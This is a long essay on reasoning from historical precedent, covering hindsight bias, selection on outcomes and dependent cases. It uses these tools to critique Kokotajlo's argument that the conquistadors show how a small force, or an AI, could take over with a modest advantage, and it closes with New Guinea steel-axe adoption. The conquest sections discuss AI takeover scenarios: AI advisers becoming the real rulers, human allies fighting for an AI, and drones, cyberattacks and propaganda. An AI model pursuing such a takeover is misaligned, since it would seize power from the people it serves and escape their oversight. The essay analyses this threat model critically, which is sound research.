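Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings since his Gurkha experiment. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it. To do this for a conquest, researchers can read what both sides expected before the fighting and look for similar ventures that failed. Otherwise, the victory seems more predictable than it was, and anything the winners had and the losers lacked seems to explain it.

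### What analogies do for decision-makers

In July 1950, after North Korea invaded the South, President Harry Truman told Congress that the 1930s had taught free nations to meet aggression firmly. Levy (1994) notes in *Learning and foreign policy* that Anthony Eden invoked the lessons of Munich over Suez, John Kennedy over missiles in Cuba, Lyndon Johnson over Vietnam and George Bush over the Persian Gulf. These crises were very different, so leaders may choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards.

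In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied the records of the Johnson administration's 1965 decisions on Vietnam. He argues that leaders used analogies to define the situation, judge the stakes and find possible responses. They also used them to assess whether a response would succeed, whether it would be right and what dangers it carried.

The Korean War was especially influential. American intervention had saved South Korea, but an advance towards the Chinese border had brought China into the war. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea therefore had a reason to intervene and a reason to do so gradually. Khong argues that this explains why Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and a much heavier attack. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that South Korea had a stable government and faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had neither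 a stable government nor a clear front line. He thought the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 was a better guide, but his colleagues disagreed.

Khong responds to the objection that officials used analogies only to justify decisions they had already made by noting that they used the same analogies in private. This is good evidence that the analogies weren't only for the public, but advisers also try to persuade one another in private. The match between the Korean analogy and the gradual escalation officials chose is stronger evidence that the analogy shaped their decision, because a general wish to intervene would not have favoured gradual escalation over a heavy attack.

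Khong largely agrees with the historian Ernest May's earlier work on how analogies go wrong. According to Blair and colleagues, May found in 1973 that policymakers rely on the first comparison that comes to mind and don't test whether it fits. Khong adds that they choose it for surface resemblances and keep it even when contrary evidence appears.

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt offered a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise decision-makers to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation before using a precedent, and then to list the similarities and differences between the past case and the present one.

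One of their cases was the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier had died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and experts thought the virus was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Like the 1918 virus, it spread from person to person and had killed a healthy young man. Unlike the 1918 virus, it had not clearly spread beyond the base, and doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that often follows influenza. President Gerald Ford's government nevertheless began a campaign to vaccinate the whole population. The pandemic never came, and officials halted the campaign that December after reports that some recipients had developed a rare paralysing illness.

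Lists of this kind make people look for differences, but they don't show which differences matter. Ball clearly stated differences of this sort when he objected to the Korean analogy, but he did not win the argument. Neustadt and May also supported their method with case histories rather than controlled trials, and they knew how each decision had turned out.

### Looking only at the successes

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the cases are all of one kind. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes retested several well-known claims based on cases chosen for their outcome. One was that developing countries grow faster when governments repress organized labour. Scholars had drawn this idea from economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, which combined fast growth with weak or repressed unions. Geddes compared labour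 repression with growth across a much wider set of developing countries. Many governments had repressed labour without fast growth, and the relationship largely disappeared.

Suppose that 100 small expeditions set out to conquer larger societies, and 90 of them have better weapons than their opponents. Ten expeditions succeed, nine of which had better weapons. The success rate is therefore 10% both for expeditions with better weapons and for those without.

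| Expeditions | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With better weapons | 9 | 81 | 90 | 10% |
| Without better weapons | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |

In a hypothetical set of 100 expeditions, ten succeed and 90 fail. Nine of the winners and 81 of the losers have better weapons than their opponents, which is 90% of each group. Learning that an expedition was better armed therefore doesn't change the estimate of its chances. A historian who studies only the winners would miss this and might conclude that weapons decided the outcome.

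If only 50 of the 100 expeditions had had better weapons, the same ten successes would support the opposite conclusion. Nine of the 50 well-armed expeditions would have succeeded (18%), against one of the other 50 (2%). The historian can't tell these two situations apart without information about the expeditions that failed. Even the full table leaves some doubt, because the original 10% success rate for expeditions without better weapons depends on a single success, and one more would have doubled it to 20%.

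Missing records cause a separate error. Suppose that chroniclers recorded every success but only one failure in nine, at the same rate for both kinds of expedition. The archive would hold ten successes and ten failures, and conquest by a small force would appear to work half the time. Readers are unlikely to correct for this without prompting. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, warns that people seldom consider what evidence is missing and that vivid detail often outweighs statistics that are better evidence. Both problems apply to the best-known conquistadors, whom people remember because they won.

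### Cases that influence one another

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent customs among some 350 peoples. When customs often occurred together, he took this as evidence of a general connection between them. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the peoples had developed their customs independently. If several had copied theirs from a common source, Tylor was counting one event several times, a difficulty researchers still call Galton's problem.

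A formula from survey statistics roughly estimates how much dependence between cases reduces the information they provide. If n cases fall into groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent cases. Ten conquests in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8, provide about as much information as 2.4 independent ones. The two failed replications of Fischhoff's experiment would count as one if they turn out to share their data.

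Copying can also make it hard to tell what caused a success. Suppose the leader of a successful expedition wins by recruiting local allies, and later leaders from the same country copy both his weapons and his diplomacy. Every success will then involve the weapons, even if the diplomacy caused it. Studying more expeditions from that country won't show which one mattered, but studying an expedition that had only one of them might.

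### What a single case can show

These problems affect claims about how often something happens or what usually causes it. But one sound case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. In the invented example, the single success without better weapons disproves the idea that a small force needs better weapons to win. Successes are therefore the right cases for testing whether a condition is necessary, since only a success without the condition could show that it isn't. The refutation fails, though, if the expedition turns out to have had better weapons or not to have won.

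A single case can also test an explanation if the records are detailed enough. In a method political scientists call process tracing, researchers work out what order of events each rival explanation implies, then check it against the records. Suppose one explanation is that steel axes drew the people of the Goroka Valley into the cash economy, and another is that the wartime occupation did. If the axes were responsible, villages that had them should have begun to sell crops before the soldiers came in 1943. If the occupation was responsible, sales should have started afterwards, and first in places that had dealings with the soldiers. Dated records from a few villages could distinguish between these explanations.

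Such evidence is stronger when the rival explanations differ more in how likely they make it. Knowing that villagers owned axes in 1945 would help very little in choosing between the explanations, because both imply it. Even a perfectly traced case does not show how common its mechanism is. For instance, estimating how often technology jumps requires also counting the technologies that improved without a jump.

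### Can a precedent show scale but not speed?

Some writers use very large precedents but draw only limited conclusions from them. In the preprint *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, Wei Roy Hua (2026) of the company 8T5 Innovations argues that AI will end typing as the default way of producing text in office work. He considers the move from speech to writing, which he dates to about 3400 BCE, the strongest structural parallel. But he argues that different transitions can predict different things, and that the timescales of past transitions are a poor guide to this one. In his view, those timescales reflect how long people took to retrain their hands for a new instrument, whereas AI removes the need for the instrument. On this reasoning, a civilization-scale precedent can indicate how large a change will be, but not how fast it will happen.

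Hua is right that the speed of past changes is a poor guide to AI. Writing spread through societies with few schools and slow transport, and nobody would expect an AI product to take as many centuries. But using the scale of past effects as a guide has problems too. His historical chapter covers writing, printing, the typewriter, the computer keyboard and the touchscreen, all of which took hold, so it can't show how often a new way of producing text has large effects. The effects of writing also took thousands of years to accumulate and depended on states, schools and law, so their scale is hard to separate from the time they had to build up.

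Hua still uses history for some estimates of speed. He expects organizations to change more slowly than individuals, as he says they did in every earlier transition, and he allows 15 to 30 years for any one organization. This is reasonable if the old causes of delay still exist. People who dictate to an AI may not need to retrain their hands, but their employers still have to change contracts, procedures and rules about who is responsible for a document. To use a past speed as evidence, we therefore need to know what caused it and whether that cause is still present.

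Hua's forecasts are easier to check than most arguments from precedent. His middle scenario puts the transition between 2035 and 2045, and he specifies results for 2028, 2030 and 2035 that would count against his thesis. Because he recorded these in advance, he and his critics will not have to rely on memory to know what he expected.

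## Histories of conquest by small forces

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay on the conquistadors, written for AI Impacts, disputed the idea that nobody could take over the world without first becoming more powerful than everyone else combined. That was how he understood the view of several people he respected, including Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Paul Christiano. In one version, which he later called "the China argument", China is far more capable than any single person but can't take over the world, so an AI would apparently need an enormous advantage over people to do it. Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors had done something similar to taking over the world with a much smaller advantage.

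### Three expeditions

Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he had read only Wikipedia articles when he wrote the essay. His cases are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean.

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the island capital, Tenochtitlan, and took Moctezuma hostage. In 1520 a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest him, because he had launched his expedition illegally. Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors, but the people of Tenochtitlan then drove him out with heavy losses. He began his final assault in May 1521 and took the city that summer.

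Francisco Pizarro ambushed the Inca emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532, killed his retinue and took him hostage. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months, then killed him and ruled through puppet emperors. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the main ports.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force | About 500 at the landing, about 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at Cajamarca | Usually about 1,000 |
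| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 at the final siege | Some Inca generals and their forces | Groups caught up in local conflicts |
| Epidemic | During the war | Before he arrived | None that helped him |
| What he took | The Aztec empire | The Inca empire | Strategic ports |

Kokotajlo's argument runs as follows:

1. All three commanders had a tiny fraction of their opponents' people and wealth.
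2. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not vastly better.
3. They knew little about the places they were attacking, and they fought among themselves.
4. A small force with a modest advantage can therefore sometimes conquer a large region quickly.
5. An AI with a modest advantage might do the same.

He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico, so he thinks equipment was only part of the explanation. He guesses that the rest was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Spaniards and Portuguese had learned from earlier conquests in the Canary Islands and along the African coast. For AI, he imagines a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. Such an AI might need no new weapons, only better software for drones, cyberattacks and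 propaganda.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected readers to accuse him of cherry-picking. He replies that one such conqueror could be a genius or lucky, but that three from the same part of Europe within a few decades can't be a coincidence. He says he had never heard of the third, Afonso, on the morning he started writing. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found one after about 20 minutes of searching.

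Kokotajlo's prediction that he would find another success was a real but weak test. He was selecting on the outcome, and he would probably have found a success whether half of all such expeditions succeeded or one in twenty. The cases also depend on one another, since he thinks Pizarro learned from Cortés. If outcomes in the three cases had a correlation of 0.8, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent cases.

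He also denies that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes, because they took the two largest empires in the Americas. But Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, estimated that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If one sets these beside the two conquered empires, the success rate is between one in seven and one in four. Kokotajlo could reply that these parties never found an empire to attack. That's a fair answer for some of them, but other ventures failed for different reasons:

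- **Florida:** In 1528 Narváez, the man Cortés had beaten in Mexico, marched inland with about 300 men. Only four survivors of the expedition reached Mexico City, eight years later.
- **Quito:** Pedro de Alvarado, who had served under Cortés, tried to seize the northern part of the Inca empire in 1534. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, describes a disastrous crossing of the snowbound Andes, after which Alvarado found that another Spaniard had got there first.
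- **Venezuela:** The Welsers, a German banking family, governed a colony there from 1528 but lost it in 1556.
- **Virginia:** Spaniards founded a settlement near the James River in 1570. According to The New York Review of Books, their own translator, Paquiquineo, led a rebellion that killed all but one of them, and Philip II cancelled further exploration of that coast.
- **Aden:** Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. In that year Afonso attacked Aden, which guards the entrance to the Red Sea, and his men's scaling ladders broke under them. He never took the port, so merchants kept a route that bypassed the Portuguese.

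Narváez and Alvarado had roughly the same weapons as Cortés and Pizarro, so their failures show that weapons were not enough. Florida had no emperor whose capture would have given Narváez control of a large population. The Maya, who lived in many separate states, resisted the Spaniards for much longer than the Aztecs did. Small forces may therefore have done best against centralized empires, which is a narrower lesson than Kokotajlo's.

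### The dispute over disease

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. He drew on books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. Around 1526 it killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which led to the civil war that was ending as Pizarro arrived. Barnett also pointed to Africa, where many states had technology no better than the Aztecs' or Incas'. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, and Europeans conquered most of the continent only in the late 19th century.

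Kokotajlo had two main replies. One was that disease did not help Afonso. The other was that if the defenders start out 10,000 times stronger than the invaders, an epidemic that kills 90% of the defenders leaves them 1,000 times stronger, so their defeat still needs an explanation.

Barnett answered that a society that has lost nine people in ten has lost its chain of command too, and has more or less stopped being a society. Another participant restated the disagreement as one about how fast power falls with population, and suggested that Barnett had in mind a loss of power of 99.9% or more. The assumptions lead to very different results:

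| Effect of the epidemic | Defenders' strength relative to the invaders' |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times |
| Half the people die, and power falls in proportion | 5,000 times |
| 90% die, and power falls in proportion | 1,000 times |
| 90% die, and power falls by 99.9% | 10 times |

Kokotajlo later said he would have guessed from equipment alone that the conquistadors could beat a force about ten times their size. Their victory would be unsurprising if the last row's assumption were correct. But he also came to think that closer to 50% than 90% of the population had died by the time of the conquests, and that later epidemics killed many more.

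Smallpox arrived at different stages of the two American conquests. In Mexico it apparently came with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and it struck Tenochtitlan after he had fled, so it can't explain how he gained his first allies or got into the city. It may have helped him take the city in 1521, though it also killed many of his allies. In Peru the epidemic came before the conquest and helped create the divisions that Pizarro exploited, so Barnett's objection is much stronger there.

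Barnett and Kokotajlo never fully agreed. Barnett accepted that small groups with little military advantage can take over large areas, but he rejected the claim that a small advantage is often enough by itself. Kokotajlo thought the crux was whether local people would have allied with the Spaniards without the epidemic. He added a caveat to his essay, limiting its conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Barnett still held that disease was the main cause when he summarized the essay for a newsletter.

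### Predictions before the reading

Before reading a 1,400-page history of both American conquests, Kokotajlo published predictions about what he would conclude. Afterwards he scored them himself. The main ones were these:

| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from disease among Cortés's allies were within a factor of ten of those among his enemies | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease | 80% | Yes |
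| There is evidence that disease later helped the Spaniards to keep control | 60% | Between unclear and no |
| The Aztecs knew less about Spanish weapons and tactics than the Spaniards knew about theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| In Mexico, steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses mattered most |
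| Disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native troops and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro based his strategy on Cortés's experience | 90% | Yes |

He deserves credit for writing these down in advance, which few people who argue from history do. But as one reader pointed out, the criteria were vague, and he judged the answers himself despite having a stake in them. The "unclear" on diplomatic cunning is only one row, but it is important because cunning is half of his explanation for the conquests.

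Another problem is the book itself, which is by William Prescott, whose histories of Mexico and Peru came out in the 1840s. Dyck describes a "Prescottian tradition" of telling the conquests as the deeds of great Europeans, with Indigenous people in secondary roles. Recent historians define their work largely in opposition to it. Kokotajlo later read several other histories and said his essay had held up, although he acknowledged that Mann's *1493* gives disease a larger part in Cortés's victory than he does.

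Kokotajlo concluded that Cortés could have won without disease, partly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months before it arrived. The claim that he ruled Mexico then comes from Cortés himself, and the historian Camilla Townsend doubts it. Townsend (2003) explains in *Burying the White Gods* that Cortés had broken the law by setting out and needed to justify himself to the king. The king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. Cortés therefore had reason to write that Moctezuma had submitted at once, since anyone who later resisted would then be a rebel.

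Cortés claimed to have arrested Moctezuma a week after reaching Tenochtitlan in November 1519. Townsend finds good evidence of an arrest only in April 1520, when Narváez's fleet appeared and Cortés had little left to lose. Until then he had sent no word of his supposed success, although he had men who could build ships. One of his captains recalled that no one went more than a musket shot from their quarters without permission. If Townsend is right, the 500 Spaniards were guests who took a hostage in an emergency, not rulers of the Aztec empire for months, and the city rose against them within weeks. Cortés might still have won without smallpox, but this evidence doesn't establish that he would have.

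### The story of the white gods

According to a famous story, the Aztecs thought Cortés was the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east as prophesied. Kokotajlo rejects the idea that they regarded the Spaniards as gods, and his argument doesn't depend on it. But the story strongly affects how people imagine an encounter across a wide technological gap, because it suggests that the weaker side will be too awestruck to respond.

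Townsend traces the story to the decades after the conquest. Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to claim in print that the Mexicans did, in 1552. Susan Gillespie studied every 16th-century text that mentions Quetzalcoatl and found that the full story did not exist until the 1560s, when the friar Bernardino de Sahagún edited the Florentine Codex. He compiled this account of Aztec life with Indigenous assistants who were sons and grandsons of Tenochtitlan's elite. Townsend suggests that a tale of omens and prophecy helped them explain why their families had failed to see the disaster coming.

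The story also has internal problems. In the same codex, people mistake an earlier explorer, Juan de Grijalva, for Quetzalcoatl in 1518. Cholula, where the god was most important, was the only city that mounted a concerted attack on Cortés during his march to the capital. The Aztecs did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god", but the word could also mean a powerful or capricious being, or a person who played a god in a ceremony. They had no other name for people who came from no known city.

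Moctezuma's actual response was practical. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. When Cortés landed, he sent painters to record the number of men, horses and boats, and messengers then reported every stage of the march. Townsend thinks he let the Spaniards into the city because he knew that they won battles in the open. A slow victory with heavy losses near the capital would have encouraged his subjects to revolt.

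The Goroka account of "men from the sky" deserves similar caution, because the speaker also gave it decades after the event and by then knew much more about who the strangers were.

### Was the lead modest?

Kokotajlo considers the Spaniards and the Aztecs fairly similar on paper, since both societies were medieval and feudal. Military historians see a much wider gap. One, citing John Guilmartin's 1991 study of the war in Peru, puts Native Americans thousands of years behind Eurasian farming societies in military technology, though often not in other fields. The Spaniards' most important advantages were old ones, such as horses, pikes and metal axes, and a Roman army fifteen centuries earlier would have had many of them too.

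Townsend also thinks that technology was decisive. Metal armour stopped most arrows, and three horses could turn a desperate fight into a rout. Cortés reported losing one man in several weeks of fighting outside the capital after the Spaniards regrouped. Kokotajlo notes, however, that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that their guns took about two minutes to reload. The advantage also depended on the terrain. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards died when they fled Tenochtitlan along its narrow causeways.

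Townsend counts ships among the decisive technologies, and ships brought Cortés reinforcements beyond the initial "500 men" credited with conquering Mexico. Kokotajlo describes Cortés as cut off from resupply, but seven ships with men and supplies arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521. Narváez's army had already brought in hundreds of men. By late April 1521 Cortés had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 foot soldiers.

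The 500 local warriors with Spanish equipment in Kokotajlo's question might have failed, however skilled they were in diplomacy, because no fleet would have come to reinforce them. Some of what he calls cunning also depended on travel and communication. Pizarro had consulted Cortés before he sailed, while the Incas had apparently heard nothing of what had happened in Mexico.

Other historians give technology less credit. According to Dyck, R. Alan Covey's *Inca Apocalypse* plays down both technology and disease in Peru. J. C. Sharman goes further in *Empires of the Weak* and denies that Europeans had any general military superiority between the late 15th and late 18th centuries. He disputes the military revolution thesis, which Kinkel's review of the book (2019) summarizes as the claim that guns and new fortresses required larger armies, which in turn required bigger bureaucracies. According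 to the publisher's description on the London Review Bookshop's page (2019), Sharman instead explains European expansion partly by disease in the Americas and by deference to strong states in Asia and Africa.

Sharman argues that the Portuguese held ports in Asia because they avoided challenging the great land powers. In another review of *Empires of the Weak*, Gordon notes that Sharman contrasts the Ottoman, Mughal and Qing land empires, which lasted for centuries, with European maritime empires, which lasted for decades. This makes Afonso's conquests a weaker model for world conquest, but it doesn't explain how he took Malacca in 1511, when the rich city-state had far more people and soldiers than he did. Malacca is probably Kokotajlo's best example of a small force winning with a modest technological lead, although even there the Portuguese ships were considerably better than their opponents'.

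The three cases therefore don't all support the same conclusion. The two commanders who overthrew empires had a wide lead in military technology, while the third had a modest lead and captured ports.

### Whose war was it?

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few exceptional Spaniards conquered an empire on their own. According to Shepherd Express' *Montezuma's Restless Ghost*, he concludes that Spain couldn't have won without large numbers of native allies, who hoped to use the Spaniards in their own struggles. Restall later decided that even the phrase "native allies" was misleading, because local leaders often started the alliances themselves. He said in Publishers Weekly's interview *Questioning the Conquest* (2017) that the 2003 book hadn't gone far enough and that many supposed facts about the conquest weren't facts.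 His later book on Cortés and Moctezuma treats the events as a Spanish-Aztec War. HistoryNet's account of that book describes Cortés as "a mediocre captain" who was lucky enough to survive a civil war among Indigenous peoples.

Kokotajlo's own numbers fit this view quite well. At the final siege, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army or less. The defenders numbered 80,000 to 300,000. The two armies may have been about the same size, so the victory itself is not very surprising. It is still remarkable that the Spaniards ended up in charge.

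Historians disagree about how much skill that took. Townsend explains the alliance with Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' most important partner, largely by fear. The Tlaxcalans were already enemies of the Aztecs, but Cortés burned more than ten of their villages, one with over 3,000 houses, before they made peace. Many allies deserted him during the siege and returned soon after another supply ship docked. Cortés was certainly shrewd, but he relied on horses, steel and ships as much as on persuasion to win and keep allies.

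In Peru the Spaniards took over an empire that a small group had built. Lakeman (2025), in *Conquest of the Incas*, estimates that about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled 8 to 10 million people, or roughly one in 80 to 100. World History Encyclopedia's *Pizarro & the Fall of the Inca Empire* describes the empire as a fragile collection of conquered states. Pizarro had to replace a ruling group, which some of its subjects were glad to see fall, rather than overpower ten million people. The Spaniards left many local rulers and systems of tribute in place for years afterwards.

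By June 2020 Kokotajlo had proposed a model that fits this evidence better than his original emphasis on size. In his talk he described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which the winner persuades people to obey. People follow a claimant partly because they expect others to, and each victory brings in more followers for the next battle. A commenter suggested that such conquest resembles an epidemic, in that once the conqueror's advantage passes a threshold, the extent of the conquest depends mostly on how many people there are to conquer. Kokotajlo agreed. If this is right, how divided the defenders are matters more than how many of them there are for each attacker. It then means little to say that a small advantage can overcome a force 1,000 times larger, and both sides of the earlier argument about a 90% loss were calculating the wrong thing.

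An AI wouldn't need to be stronger than humanity if some people were willing to fight for it. But it would need those people, at least at first. Several of Cortés's allies both refused to fight for him and changed sides, and an AI's allies could do the same.

### Two years or forty

Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521, a little over two years after Cortés landed. The conquest of Peru looks even faster or much slower, depending on which event one treats as its end.

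| Event in Peru | Time since the meeting at Cajamarca |
|---|---|
| Pizarro captures Atahualpa, November 1532 | Same day |
| Spaniards take Cuzco, the capital, 1533 | About a year |
| Manco Inca rebels and besieges Cuzco, 1536 | About 4 years |
| Inca resistance ends, 1572 | About 40 years |

The Spaniards seized Cuzco within a year, and a 36-year guerrilla war followed, according to World History Encyclopedia's account of Kim MacQuarrie's *The Last Days of the Incas*. Restall uses the term "myth of completion" for the belief that the Spaniards had finished their conquests by the mid-16th century. According to one commenter, the last Indigenous rebellion in Mexico did not end until 1933.

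Kokotajlo thinks that formal end dates matter less than the last moment at which the defenders could still have expelled the invaders. This is a sensible standard for AI too, because people would want to know how long they had to act. But it is hard to apply, because knowing that the Incas lost makes it easier to call their defeat settled at Cajamarca in 1532. Although Manco Inca later failed to retake Cuzco, he wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, so the Incas may have had a chance for at least four years after Cajamarca.

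These dates mark changes of government and do not measure how fast technology spread. Most people in Mexico and Peru kept farming with the tools they had.

### The four claims after the conquests

The Spaniards' horses and steel came from many centuries of Eurasian development, and the Atlantic had kept them out of the Americas. The conquests brought this old technology against opponents who had not faced it before, so they are not evidence of a sudden jump in the technological frontier.

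There is a little evidence about how quickly invaded societies took up new weapons and tactics. Townsend describes Aztec warriors who quickly learned to use captured lances, made extra-long spears against cavalry and steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire. They could do much less with captured guns because they had no powder, and they sank a captured cannon in the lake. Dyck notes that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. So people learned tactics within months but couldn't produce the equipment in time. These wartime examples from losing sides don't show how fast a society takes up new tools in peacetime.

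A weaker form of the claim about a decisive lead still holds. Kokotajlo is right that a small group doesn't need more power than everyone else combined, even if historians reject much of his account. But Cortés and Pizarro had wide military leads, divided opponents and a supply of reinforcements. Afonso, with a modest lead, took Malacca but failed to take Aden. An AI company a few months ahead of its rivals is hard to compare with Cortés unless those months amount to a very large difference in capability.

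Change felt abrupt to the Aztecs even though they had warning. Moctezuma had known about the ships for two years and had an accurate count of the men and horses. He asked priests and sages from across his realm to search their books for an explanation of who these people were, but almost none of them could tell him anything useful.

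## Field studies of a single new technology in a small society

Aztec warriors had only months to learn how to deal with horses and guns while defending their city. Several anthropologists have studied how people take up a new tool without the pressure of an invasion. They arrived within a few decades of the tool, while people could still describe life without it. Their best-known cases are steel axes in New Guinea and Australia and snowmobiles in Lapland. Historians and archaeologists have reconstructed two more, a script in the Cherokee Nation and horses on the Great Plains. In all of these cases the technology, or at least the idea for it, came from outside, so they are evidence about followers rather than societies at the technological frontier.

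### From stone to steel in the New Guinea Highlands

The Siane of New Guinea used only stone tools when Michael Leahy entered their lands in 1933. In his thesis, *Economic Change among the Siane Tribes of New Guinea* (1957), the anthropologist Richard Salisbury-Rowswell found that steel had completely replaced stone within the next 20 years. He later turned the thesis into a book, *From Stone to Steel*, under the name Richard Salisbury.

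Most Siane got steel without dealing with a European. After 1933 a few parties crossed the north of their territory, but no Europeans returned to the main southern part until the mid-1940s. People living near the new airstrips and a mission passed the axes on in bride-price and other ceremonial payments between clans. Siane men in turn gave axes to groups that no patrol had visited. Elsewhere in the Highlands, the Baruya had already switched to steel obtained from their trading partners when an Australian patrol first reached them in 1951. Dating their adoption of steel from that patrol would wrongly make it look instantaneous.

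"Big men", the Siane's leading organizers of ceremonies, got steel axes first. A big man needed only one for his own work, so he lent the others or gave them away in payments. Clan members had a right to borrow any tool its owner wasn't using, so a few axes could do a lot of work before every man had his own. Steel axes soon reached all adult men, though nobody recorded the year. Related groups to the south were still using stone axes in the 1950s, so supply seems to have affected the speed of adoption at least as much as willingness did.

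Not everyone wanted steel when they first saw it. On the 1930 expedition, Leahy offered a man living near the Siane a steel axe for a pig. The man refused, but eagerly accepted a strip of small shells instead. Shells were already used in marriage payments, whereas he may never have seen a steel axe cut anything.

### How much time steel saved

Salisbury-Rowswell tried to measure what the axes did for men's working time:

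| Men's activities | Share of time with stone axes (reconstructed) | Share of time with steel axes (observed in 1953) |
|---|---|---|
| Food, houses and tools | 80% | 50% |
| Ceremonies and disputes | About 5% | 18% |
| Visiting friends | About 5% | 6% |
| New activities, such as government work and football | None | 17% |
| Sickness | 10% | 10% |

For the 1953 figures, he followed 12 of the roughly 90 men and youths in one clan, three at a time, over a preliminary week and nine further weeks, without telling them. His sample included both village officials but only three of the 34 youths. This distorted the average only slightly, since weighting each group by its actual size gives about 47% for food, houses and tools instead of 50%. A bigger worry is that he watched only between June and October, when nobody happened to build a house.

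The figures for the stone period come from the memories of Siane men, who said that clearing and fencing a garden had taken three or four times as long with stone axes, or 30 to 45 days instead of 10 to 15. They made a new garden every three or four months. At the middle of each range, a man with a steel axe spent about 44 days a year on this work. If stone took 3.5 times as long, he would have needed another 109 days, or 30% of the year, which accounts for the whole difference between 80% in the stone period and 50% with steel.

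Later researchers had people fell trees and clear land with both kinds of axe and compared the times. William Townsend's ratio, published in 1969, was 4.4 to 1. Maurice Godelier and José Garanger found 2.5 to 1 among the Baruya in 1973, and Paul Sillitoe's work among the Wola, also in the Highlands, suggests that the advantage may have been smaller still. Applying such ratios to the Siane's gardens gives very different pictures of the past:

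| Time needed with stone, relative to steel | Extra days a year with stone | Men's time on food, houses and tools in the stone period |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 times | 149 | 91% |
| 3.5 times (the Siane's own estimate) | 109 | 80% |
| 2.5 times | 66 | 68% |
| 1.5 times (hypothetical) | 22 | 56% |

The highest ratio can't be right for all of the Siane's garden work, because 91% of time for subsistence and 10% for sickness add up to more than 100%. With the Baruya ratio, the estimate of men's time freed by steel is 18% instead of 30%. The calculation assumes that gardens stayed the same size and that other work took as long as before, and neither assumption is quite true. Steel probably saved men a lot of labour, but nobody knows the amount to within a factor of two.

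Days of work per garden can reveal a discontinuity. For Siane men, this measure fell by perhaps 60 to 75% in at most 20 years, with no sign of a comparable fall just beforehand. Women's work showed no jump. Their tools did not change, and Salisbury-Rowswell estimated that they spent about 80% of their time on subsistence both before and after. He based this estimate on women's regular daily routine, and didn't follow individual women as he had the men.

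### Where the saved time went

The Siane already had enough food, and the area they cultivated rose only slightly. Men used the time to go to more ceremonies, and whole villages began to attend weddings that had once drawn only close relatives and one or two big men. The Siane also seem to have fought more. In one valley Salisbury-Rowswell recorded three large wars between 1938 and 1945, in which victors burned villages and drove clans into exile. He heard of only four burnings in the previous 25 years. He didn't claim this record was complete, and people may have remembered the recent wars better.

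Bride-prices rose too. A family had once given two or three broken pieces of pearl shell and a few other valuables for a bride, but groups close to the European settlements now had more shells and could offer more. Women began to marry men from those groups or leave their husbands for them, so villages further out had to raise their own payments. The inflation spread outwards for about 20 years. Big men gained most, because they handled the payments.

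Steel axes can't account for all of these changes among the Siane. Europeans also brought in shells, which were the main reason bride-prices rose. The axes gave men free time for ceremonies and wars, but the shells and axes arrived together, so we can't tell from the Siane alone what either would have done without the other.

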